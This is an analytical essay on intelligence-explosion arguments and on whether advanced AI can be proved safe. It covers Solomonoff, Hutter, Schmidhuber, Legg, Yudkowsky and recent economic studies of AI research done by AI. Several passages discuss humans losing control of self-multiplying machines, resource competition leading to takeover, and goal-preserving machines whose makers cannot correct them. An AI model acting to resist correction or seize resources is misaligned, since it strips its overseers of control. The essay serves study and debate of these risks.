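Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction behind universal AI, put the idea of an intelligence explosion into mathematical form in 1985. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a definite date, which he called the "infinity point". Hutter and Legg are among the paper's fourteen authors.

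Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, and gives it in a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Machines as capable as people then take over, and each doubling still needs two years of their work. After the first doubling they get through two years of work in one calendar year, after the next in six months, and so on. The total time is

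$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

and it contains infinitely many doublings. If the speed $s$ rises smoothly instead of in jumps, it obeys

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k s^2, \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1-kt}.$$

One factor of $s$ gives ordinary exponential growth, in which each improvement is proportional to the present speed. The other comes from the researchers themselves working $s$ times faster. If speed starts out growing at a rate that would double it every two years, $k$ is about 0.35 per year and speed becomes infinite after 2.9 years.

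Hutter expects the laws of physics to keep growth from becoming literally infinite. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits that enormous change is possible before growth has to stop. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's history of growth, in which the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought that superhuman machines might shorten the doubling time to a month or a week. But Hutter warns that people who draw such curves can choose their data to suit them, and he credits Schmidhuber with pointing this out.

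The weak part of Solomonoff's argument is the second factor of $s$, which requires every part of the research to speed up along with the researchers. If a factory needs three months to make a new chip, designers who think a thousand times faster than people will experience the wait as 250 years. Hutter assumes that the machines would also supply blueprints for faster factories. Unless they can speed up every step, the slowest one will eventually limit how fast the research goes.

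### A thousand times faster

Hutter wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?* as a reply to David Chalmers, whose 2010 article he calls the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers avoided defining intelligence and argued that many mental capacities accompany it, that those capacities might explode, and that intelligence might therefore explode too. Hutter mostly agrees, but he objects that the argument leaves open what a society of beings with such capacities would be like, and whether anybody would notice the explosion.

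He therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. To compare them, he imagines a virtual society of software people, perhaps scans of human brains, living in something like the online world Second Life. He calls them insiders and calls the biological people who watch them at normal speed outsiders.

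If engineers moved such a society from a computer that ran it at human speed to one a thousand times faster, the people and their surroundings would speed up together.

| Event | Time for insiders | Time for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence test inside | 30 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| A research career inside | 20 years | 7.3 days |
| A sentence spoken by an outsider | 50 minutes | 3 seconds |
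| A laboratory experiment outside | 19 years | 1 week |

The insiders notice no change in their own lives, because their clocks, heartbeats and falling cups have all sped up by the same factor. Somebody who could answer 25 of the 40 test questions in half an hour still answers 25 in half an hour by their clocks. She has the same thoughts she would have had on the old computer, only sooner. An outsider with a stopwatch sees her finish in 1.8 seconds and might well call her a genius. The insiders can discover the change only by looking at the outside world, where everybody seems to have become extremely slow. If their speed kept rising along Solomonoff's curve, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time for us, and they would see the outside world come to a halt.

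Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence leads to the same conclusion as the insiders' test, because it adds up reward over cycles of action and perception regardless of how many seconds a cycle takes. Learner, the toy agent that scored 0.135, would still score 0.135 if it and its buttons worked a thousand times faster.

Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think between observations, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions, up to some limit on what anyone can do with a given amount of information. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each decision but less time to think about it. The extra computing power could also be used to run more insiders at the old speed. A larger society would produce more inventions per year, and one might regard it as a single, more intelligent organism, as people sometimes do with ant colonies. But Hutter sees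 no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

Outsiders would understand less and less. At first they could record events and replay them slowly, although if the society ran a thousand times faster than they did, one day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch. Later their recorders would be too slow. Hutter also argues from information theory that an efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. Outsiders might therefore see a strange physical process and never connect it with intelligence. Brain implants would help only for a while, because only the artificial part would grow.

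Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened, since insiders may notice nothing and outsiders may see only noise. This is a good question about the word "intelligence", but the answer matters less for safety. A society of ordinary minds that does twenty years of weapons research in a week is dangerous to its neighbours, at least if it can do most of the work without physical tests.

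In their 2026 paper, Genewein and colleagues count speed and numbers towards superintelligence. Their standard is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, would qualify. By this standard, a speed explosion could produce superintelligence without any single mind becoming cleverer.

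### The bound set by AIXI

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Hutter admits that, at face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because the score cannot grow without limit, but he then explains why this conclusion may not follow.

Hutter's simplest example of an upper limit on intelligence is a world that contains only tic-tac-toe. Perfect play is easy to learn, and a player who has learned it can't become more intelligent, however fast its computer. Chess also has perfect play, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game would take far too much computation, so chess players can keep improving without ever reaching the limit. AIXI is similarly out of reach, except that no computer can calculate its choices exactly even in principle.

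A bound only prevents an explosion if we are already close to it, and the score is a poor guide to how close we are. In the toy example with the Constant and Alternating worlds, the best possible agent starts with *up*, sees from the reward which world it is in, and makes every remaining press correctly, scoring 0.141. Learner scores 0.135, which is 96 per cent of the maximum, although it never learns to alternate in the Alternating world and so misses a third of the reward available there. Its score is still high because Alternating has a low weight.

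The full measure has the same feature in an extreme form. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to an agent's score. If designing vaccines were an environment of that complexity, learning to do it would hardly change the agent's score.

Hutter considers how much power a small gain might bring. In a society of agents close to AIXI, he suggests, a tiny advantage on the scale might decide who survives. He compares this to sports in which a split second separates the winner from everyone else, and admits that the analogy is weak. Gambling provides a stronger one. Two players start with 100 dollars each and bet a dollar a round until one of them has all the money. If one player wins 51 per cent of the rounds, her chance of ending up with everything is

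$$\frac{1}{1+(0.49/0.51)^{100}} \approx 0.98.$$

Changing the scale can also remove the bound. As a program's intelligence $I$ approaches 1, $1/(1-I)$ goes to infinity. Hutter mentions this trick but doesn't think it amounts to a real explosion, since a program that goes from 0.998 to 0.999 has barely improved at chess. He is right not to rely on it, but the trick does show that whether intelligence is bounded depends as much on the choice of scale as on the mind being measured.

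So the existence of AIXI settles very little. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that speed doesn't explain, and he sees no good reason for the progression to stop at humans. But he says he cannot rule out that we are already about as good as possible at achieving our goals. Genewein and colleagues are a little firmer. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

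### How agnostic Hutter is

Hutter says his conclusions are speculative, though he is more definite about some than others. For most of the paper, he assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision stops the process.

| Question | Hutter's answer in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Will computing resources explode? | Yes, in what he calls the default scenario |
| Must intelligence explode as well? | No, not necessarily |
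| Could better algorithms cause an explosion on fixed hardware? | Implausible |
| Will ordinary people be able to follow events? | Only for a short period |
| Will people keep control of the machines' goals? | No |
| Can anybody still prevent it? | Politically very difficult, and it may already be unavoidable |
| Is it desirable? | He declines to discuss it |

Hutter can fairly be called agnostic about whether intelligence can explode, but he expects people to lose control of the machines. Whatever goals the first builders choose, he writes, "ultimately we will lose control", because the machines will build further machines, and those that want more computing resources will get more of them and multiply. This argument depends on competition among many agents, and it works even if no machine ever becomes much more intelligent than a person. Hutter says that a world with a single mind or a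 very powerful government might be quite different and more peaceful, but he leaves such worlds aside.

Hutter agrees with Chalmers that if anything prevents a singularity, it will most likely be people deciding against it, and that this isn't very likely. He compares humanity to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but doesn't have powerful enough engines.

In *Hutter on Singularity*, a blog post about the thirteen responses to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hanson called Hutter's the best apart from his own. He hadn't learned much from it, but he found Hutter relatively savvy on social issues. He read Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster, but sure that there was plenty of room for improvement overall.

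Hanson disagreed with Hutter about the outsiders. Farmers found industrial cities harder to understand as change there got faster, but understanding them never suddenly became impossible. Farmers displaced foragers quickly because farming needs land. Industry needs much less land, and farming has continued alongside it for many of industry's doubling times. He thought old ways of life might last just as long beside a machine economy if land wasn't central to it.

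This is less comforting than it sounds, because Hanson measures the delay in doubling times of the new economy. Fifty doublings would take 750 years in an economy that doubles every 15 years. But he thinks the new economy could double every month or even every week. Fifty doublings would take about four years at the monthly rate and less than a year at the weekly rate.

### Schmidhuber and the fastest algorithm

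In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel asked how likely it was that an AI at or below the human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered "High for the next few decades", mainly because he thought some of his own group's research had nearly reached that point.

The work he had in mind included the Gödel machine. Such a machine might search for a very long time before proving that any rewrite is worthwhile, so Schmidhuber proposed starting it with HSEARCH, an algorithm that Hutter published in 2002. Given a precisely defined type of problem, such as splitting whole numbers into their prime factors, HSEARCH goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably solve every problem of that type within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best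 time limit proven so far.

Let $T^*(x)$ be the time that the fastest provably correct program needs for a particular problem $x$. HSEARCH then needs at most

$$T(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,T^*(x) + c .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. The constant $c$ covers the search for proofs, and depends on the type of problem but not on $x$. So for a large enough problem, HSEARCH is almost as fast as the best algorithm. Schmidhuber concluded that the blueprint for a universal AI already existed, since almost all imaginable problems are big enough to make $c$ negligible.

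The trouble is that $c$ is enormous. Suppose the proof it needs is only 200 bits long, or 25 characters of ordinary text. There are about $1.6\times10^{60}$ strings of that length. A supercomputer that had checked $10^{18}$ of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4\times10^{35}$. A problem big enough to make such a constant negligible would itself need far more than $10^{60}$ steps, so nobody could solve it. The result therefore holds for "almost all problems" in the mathematical sense, but not for any that people will ever solve.

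A reader made a similar objection in the comments under the Q&A, writing that a brute-force search for the best program under a megabyte involves numbers like $2^{10^6}$. That number has 301,030 digits, so it hardly matters whether one is counting operations or ages of the universe. Another reader replied that Schmidhuber knew this and liked to present his research in its "sexiest light".

In the same answer, Schmidhuber acknowledged the "ominous constant slowdown" and said that it was the only reason not to give up computer science research. He hoped that scaling the theory down would soon lead to practical general problem solvers. That was possible, but the theorem about HSEARCH gives no reason to expect it, because it doesn't show how to make $c$ smaller. The Gödel machine doesn't make its first rewrite easier to find either, because it has to rely on its initial search until then. The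 mathematics proves that a kind of optimal self-improvement exists, but it doesn't make self-improvement within days likely. Schmidhuber's "High" depends on progress that he expected but had not yet seen.

### Legg's two doubts

Kruel asked Legg for the probability that a human-level AI running at human speed, with a very fast internet connection, would become superhuman within hours, within days and within five years. Legg gave no numbers. He complained that "human level" was vague, because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others, and it would matter a great deal which ones.

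He then said that the people who understood the machine would probably be the ones to scale it up to a significantly superhuman level, and that it would be likely to improve itself only after that. This matters for safety because a human team would be making decisions during the first big increase in ability and would have a chance to stop.

Legg didn't know how fast the later self-improvement would go, saying it "could be very fast, could be impossible". Even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from more computing power. Hutter's computable agent AIXI*tl* has this problem. Its computing time doubles with each bit added to the programs it considers, so a computer a thousand times faster lets it consider programs only ten bits longer. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions of such methods need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily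 in intelligence.

But AIXI*tl* is an unusually wasteful design. The same paper points out that progress in chess and other hard problems has come mainly from searching more cleverly, and a machine that does research might find cleverer methods. Whether returns diminish too fast for an explosion therefore depends on how AI research goes, and by 2026 there was some evidence about that.

### AI research done by AI

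Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the most useful test so far. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing power. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that $A$ doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally good model. Write $\dot A$ for the rate at which $A$ improves. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent rise in $A$ raises $\dot A$ by more than 1 per cent:

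$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{d\log \dot A}{d\log A} > 1 .$$

Solomonoff's argument assumes that $\mathcal{E}$ is 2. Small differences in $\mathcal{E}$ around 1 have enormous effects. If efficiency initially doubles every two years and $\mathcal{E}$ stays constant, then after 29 years efficiency has multiplied by about 1,000 when $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.9, by about 23,000 when it is 1, and has reached infinity when it is 1.1.

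Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Progress could still slow down with machines doing all the research, if new ideas became harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a single scale. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles for progress to keep its pace. For better AI alone to double research effort, each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

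Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. Early in that period it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09. Gains of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

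I would trust the direction of this result more than the margin.

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ. The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
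| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

All four growth rates come from published research, although some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. At the highest rate, a gain of 9 per cent would already be enough. The 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had brought no gain, the last eight would have averaged 19 per cent per point, or 9 per cent if the total improvement were twofold instead of fourfold.

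Other evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

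The most obvious obstacle is the need to run experiments. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. More artificial researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same computers. Genewein and colleagues add that self-improvement needs a fast and reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, and nobody has one for general intelligence beyond the human level.

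Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI learns to make one of them almost free. Total efficiency doubles, then stops rising until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI may speed up first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without a similar speedup in the rest of the economy.

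This evidence fits Schmidhuber's account least well. The few decades he gave aren't over, but so far AI has improved AI over months, inside large companies, with people and expensive experiments involved. The systems that do find better algorithms, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use a language model to propose programs and then test those programs, so they avoid the search for proofs that made HSEARCH hopeless.

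Hutter's separation of speed from intelligence has held up better, since fast artificial researchers who must wait for slow experiments are in much the same position as his insiders. But in his default scenario computing resources grow hyperbolically, whereas Genewein and colleagues describe a decade of roughly steady exponential growth. He also thought an explosion on fixed hardware was implausible. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues tests a similar claim and supports him for now, though a different growth rate could remove that support.

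Legg's answer best fits the evidence so far. Human teams have scaled up AI with increasing help from AI itself, and the returns are still too uncertain to say whether the process will accelerate or slow down. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on running AI for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this spending and ask the companies to release it.

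## Whether an advanced AI can be proved safe in advance

If nobody can say how fast machines will improve themselves, the cautious course is to make sure that a machine is harmless before switching it on. The Singularity Institute's Friendly AI programme aimed to do this, ideally with a mathematical proof. Kruel asked Legg and Schmidhuber whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build human-level AI, and both were sceptical. Legg didn't see how anyone could analyse the safety of a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, and he had already proved theorems about how little anyone can prove about powerful learning programs. Schmidhuber thought people would build machines with all sorts of goals, whatever anybody had proved about one of them.

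### Legg's theorems about prediction

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. As a student at IDSIA, Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable program can be both simple and nearly as general.

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that reads the first bits of an endless sequence and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length of its shortest program.

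A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A thousand random bits followed by zeros forever take about a thousand bits to describe, but a program that always guesses 0 will learn the sequence. A predictor has trouble with sequences designed to defeat it. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit it saw will be wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …

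Legg's construction does the same to any predictor $p$. Run $p$, write down the opposite of its guess, show it the result, and repeat. The program that generates this sequence, $\omega_p$, consists of $p$ and a few lines of code for flipping bits, so for some small constant $c$

$$K(\omega_p) \le K(p) + c .$$

Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It can't learn $\omega_p$, so the complexity of $\omega_p$ must be greater than $n$. Therefore

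$$K(p) \;\ge\; K(\omega_p) - c \;>\; n - c .$$

A predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Random guessing doesn't help, because a sequence can always continue with whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability.

Legg also showed that such predictors exist and needn't be much longer than this minimum. For $n = 1{,}000$, about 1,021 bits plus another constant are enough. Most of those bits record how many programs of up to 1,000 bits go on producing output forever. Once the predictor has found that many such programs, it can ignore the rest. But no general method can calculate the number, so the proof doesn't show how to write the predictor.

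His other main theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that can express statements of the form "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$". For every $n$, infinitely many of these statements are true, but when $n$ is above some threshold $m$, the axioms don't prove any of them.

To see why, suppose a program searches all possible proofs until it finds one for a given $n$, then prints the predictor $p$ that the proof is about. The program is short, since it needs only the axioms, the search procedure and the number $n$. If it succeeded, it would be a short description of $p$. But $p$ has no description much shorter than $n$ bits, so for large $n$ the search can never succeed. If the axioms and search procedure took 1,000 bits and the number $n$ another 20 (figures invented for illustration), no such proof would exist once $n$ was a little above 1,020. For reasonable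 choices of axioms and computer, Legg put the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits, which is about two lines of text.

He extended both results to computable agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict their rewards. He concluded that beyond some point researchers would have to develop very general learning programs mainly by experiment.

The theorems are correct, but they are about a strange class of sequences. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$-th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, for all large enough $n$. At $n = 100$, a machine performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to take that many. The data that a real AI has to learn from surely comes from processes that need less computation. But the short predictor is far too slow to be practical, and any predictor fast enough to use fails on the sequence made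 by flipping each of its guesses, which is only slightly harder to compute than the guesses themselves. The theorems don't show whether such failures will ever matter.

### From power to safety

In the same year, Legg sketched an argument on his blog that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly. One later reader took its main idea to be that a proof that a machine is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, and that this is impossible for reasons like Gödel's. The argument didn't hold up, but Legg's separate theorems about prediction, which went into his doctoral thesis, still stand.

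That reasoning is valid, but it doesn't rule out a proof of safety. If no proof exists that a machine is powerful, then no proof exists that it is both powerful and safe. There may still be a proof that it is safe, or that it is safe if it is powerful. Someone who had proved the machine safe could switch it on and find out by experiment how powerful it was.

Suppose a predictor controls the heating in a greenhouse, and its commands pass through ten lines of code that replace any setting above 30 degrees with 30. An engineer doesn't need to know anything about the predictor to prove that the system never sets the heating above 30 degrees. The same proof would work even if the predictor were one of those whose power nobody can prove.

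Researchers at MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, proved that two identical programs can cooperate in a game where each would gain by cheating the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let $C$ be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of $C$ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so $C$ is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any system that can prove "if $C$ is provable, then $C$" can also prove $C$. The programs therefore find a proof of $C$ and cooperate. The original proof assumed unlimited computing power, but in 2016 MIRI published a version for programs with limited resources.

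A different impossibility argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. For any harmless program $X$, someone could write a new program that runs $X$ and then opens the gates of a dam if $X$ stops. A perfect checker for dangerous programs would have to determine whether $X$ stops, so no perfect checker can exist. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used computability theory in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently complex AI. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

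The Cambridge reply is right, because nobody needs a checker that works for every program. A checker can reject any program it can't verify, and engineers can keep rewriting a program until the checker accepts it. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post *Nonsentient Optimizers*, one reader argued that people can't prove what a superintelligent machine will do if even the machine doesn't know. Another answered that he could probably prove from a chess program's code that all its moves would be legal, even though he couldn't predict them.

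In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system that people now use, does what its specification says. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000, and the work took around 20 person-years. The team designed the code with the proof in mind. Nobody designs the hundreds of billions of numbers in a large language model this way, because training produces them.

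Friendliness is also much harder to define than a legal chess move. The rules of chess refer only to the board, whereas harm depends on what happens to people after the machine acts. A proof would need a mathematical model of the world and a definition of harm, and would be only as good as both. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, adds that the proof might contain a mistake, and that any machine people could build would differ greatly from the theory behind it, as the runnable approximations of AIXI do. These are better reasons than Legg's theorems to doubt that friendliness can be proved.

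### Legg's chicken and egg

By 2011 Legg was no longer relying on an impossibility proof. He told Kruel that the question involved "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. This implies that proofs might become possible once there is a design to study.

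He had argued with Yudkowsky about this three years earlier. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he came to see his early plans for AI as potentially fatal. He decided not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He wrote that being more careful than every rival project wouldn't help if the most careful project still killed everyone.

Legg replied in the comments that this strategy was risky because people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for a solution would come second and have little influence on the future. His aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would probably kill us than one whose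 builders had never considered safety and that would almost certainly kill us.

Yudkowsky answered that safety wasn't a separate module that someone could add. He described Friendly AI as AGI research that ruled out a large share of possible designs as unstable. Legg said his point still stood, because Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many and was attempting an even harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in reaching AGI first with a plan that nobody knew to be good.

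If $q$ is the chance that your group builds the first powerful AI, and your design is safe with probability $s$ while a careless rival's is safe with probability $r$, the chance of a good outcome is

$$q\,s + (1-q)\,r .$$

In an invented example, $s$ might be 0.95 with a proof, but waiting for the proof might reduce $q$ to 0.02. Without the proof, $s$ might be 0.4 and $q$ 0.3. If $r$ is 0.05, waiting gives about a 7 per cent chance of a good outcome and going ahead gives about 16 per cent, which favours Legg's position. If going ahead also makes the rivals hurry and $r$ falls to zero, or if $s$ without a proof is only 0.1, the advantage of going ahead shrinks or disappears. Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about $s$. He thought it was close to zero without a real solution, so winning the race would gain almost nothing.

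A reader of the Kruel interview found a weakness in the chicken-and-egg argument. Researchers could study a family of designs, verify that every member was safe, and then look for a powerful one. The greenhouse limiter is an example, since it is safe with any predictor. But they would have to choose the family before knowing which designs will succeed. A group that had spent the 2000s proving theorems about logical reasoners would have had little to say about large language models. This supports Legg, and so does the fact that researchers can now experiment on real systems that nobody could have described in 2011.

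Waiting for a concrete design before analysing its safety has a drawback, which he partly acknowledged in the same interview. He warned that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Much of the safety analysis would then have to happen during that race.

### Schmidhuber's recipe

Schmidhuber answered Kruel's question by quoting one of his own papers: "All attempts at making sure there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed." *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* reproduces his argument, which has four steps.

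1. Somebody publishes code for a practical self-improving AI that accepts any utility function.
2. Many users give it many different goals, which often conflict at least partly with those of humans.
3. The resulting machines compete for physical resources.
4. The laws of physics and the supply of resources decide which goals help a machine to multiply, and machines with those goals become dominant.

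He added that the survivors would decide afterwards which values had been good.

The word "only" is important in Schmidhuber's sentence, because his four steps leave open the possibility that someone could build a friendly machine and prove it friendly. He assumes that a machine reliably pursues whatever goal its user gives it. One user could give a machine a friendly goal and have a proof that the machine would keep it, but other users could still give their machines different goals. Even a complete answer to Legg's doubts would not weaken this argument, because the argument depends on what people do.

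Any objection therefore also has to address what people would do. A commenter under the interview accepted the argument but was shocked that Schmidhuber had missed its apparent implication that anyone who finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. The commenter suspected that refusing to publish was unthinkable in academia. Kruel offered to raise the point with Schmidhuber, but another reader worried that criticism from laymen might put him off the subject. Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have replied.

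Keeping the recipe secret would only delay the outcome if others could steal it or discover it for themselves. Whether a delay is useful depends on how fast the first machine improves. Another reader noticed that Schmidhuber had just called self-improvement within hours or days likely, which fits badly with a long competition among many machines. The first one might take control before its rivals had started. If users switch on new machines at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that no rival starts within a time $\tau$ is

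$$e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

If one new machine appears each week (again an invented rate), the first has a 65 per cent chance of being alone for three days but only about a 1 per cent chance of being alone for a month. Schmidhuber's competition therefore requires either slow improvement or a great many users starting at once. Someone replied to the reader that the world is big and that practical obstacles, such as having no body, might delay even a very intelligent machine.

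Companies now let anyone download and retrain some capable AI models but keep others private. This makes Schmidhuber's first two steps look realistic, at least for models somewhat behind the best. But companies and governments can decide what gets published, so his argument supports controlling who gets the recipe as much as it supports despair.

### Keeping a goal

If somebody put a friendly goal into a Gödel machine, the machine would strongly tend to keep it, because it evaluates any new utility function by the old one. Suppose its goal is to print stamps, and it can expect to print a million if it keeps this goal but only fifty if it adopts the goal of making people happy. It won't make the change, because that would lead to fewer stamps. It would change its goal if it could prove that this led to more stamps, for instance because a reliable partner had promised to print two million in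 return.

Yudkowsky used a similar argument against people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful machine could rewrite any constraint in its code. He pointed out that being able to change one's motives doesn't provide a motive for doing so. He wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't now want people to die.

A proof that a machine will keep its goal doesn't show that the goal is good. If the axioms are consistent, Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite is globally optimal holds equally for a utility function $u$ and for $-u$, which rewards the exact opposite. If $u$ measures human welfare, the theorem guarantees that a machine using $u$ will make only rewrites that serve people, but also that a machine using $-u$ will make only rewrites that harm them. Schmidhuber writes in his survey, *2006*, that even a rewrite that destroys the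 proof searcher can be optimal in this sense. The new program would still pursue the goal, but without the proof searcher that had protected it.

In *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished whether a machine keeps its goals from whether those goals are good. He asked how a machine could keep its original goals while improving itself beyond its makers' understanding, and he called such a machine "steadfast" rather than "provably Friendly". A steadfast machine with a badly written goal would be worse than one whose goals drifted, since its makers might never get the chance to correct their mistake.

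The machine might not keep its original goal. Schmidhuber also describes a version that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change will not make things worse. This version could replace its utility function with one that differs only in situations that are impossible under its axioms. If the axioms were wrong and one of those situations arose, the machine would pursue a goal that nobody had chosen.

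Löb's theorem, which helped the two game-playing programs to cooperate, is an obstacle here. Suppose the machine is considering replacing itself with a faster successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs. To approve the successor in general, the machine has to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. But according to Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove, so the machine can't give general approval to a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

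In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) discussed with the programmer Wei Dai how the Gödel machine could avoid problems of this kind. Yudkowsky had suggested treating rewrites of the proof checker separately from all other rewrites. Dai thought that carefully choosing the initial axioms, and building the utility function into them, would be enough. Schmidhuber's answer to worries about later rewrites is that the machine makes the first one only after proving that it is useful, taking into account all its consequences, including every later rewrite. This answer holds whenever such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem suggests that it often won't. The machine then stays as it is, which is safe but strongly tempts its builders to drop the proof requirement.

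### The answer from the Friendly AI side

Yudkowsky's general reply to the sceptics was that nobody should declare a problem impossible before studying it in the best available technical detail, especially when the stakes are so high. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes this passage and agrees with it in his work on whether people can control advanced AI. Yudkowsky's reply is a fair answer to Legg's blog sketch, which failed under examination. It is a weaker answer to the chicken-and-egg argument, in which Legg didn't claim that the problem was impossible.

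In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making an AGI project's machine safe by handing over results thirty years later, just as the project was about to destroy the world. He thought the project would have to have worked with enough concern for safety "from the ground up". If he was right, a concrete design might arrive too late to be useful, because a design chosen only for its power might have no safe version. He and Legg agreed that safety and design belonged together, but disagreed about whether safety work could start before anyone knew roughly what the design would be.

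MIRI did not produce the safety proof it had sought. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. Legg had made a similar prediction in 2008, when he said that working out how to make AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Unlike Legg, MIRI concluded that governments should stop the race to build it.

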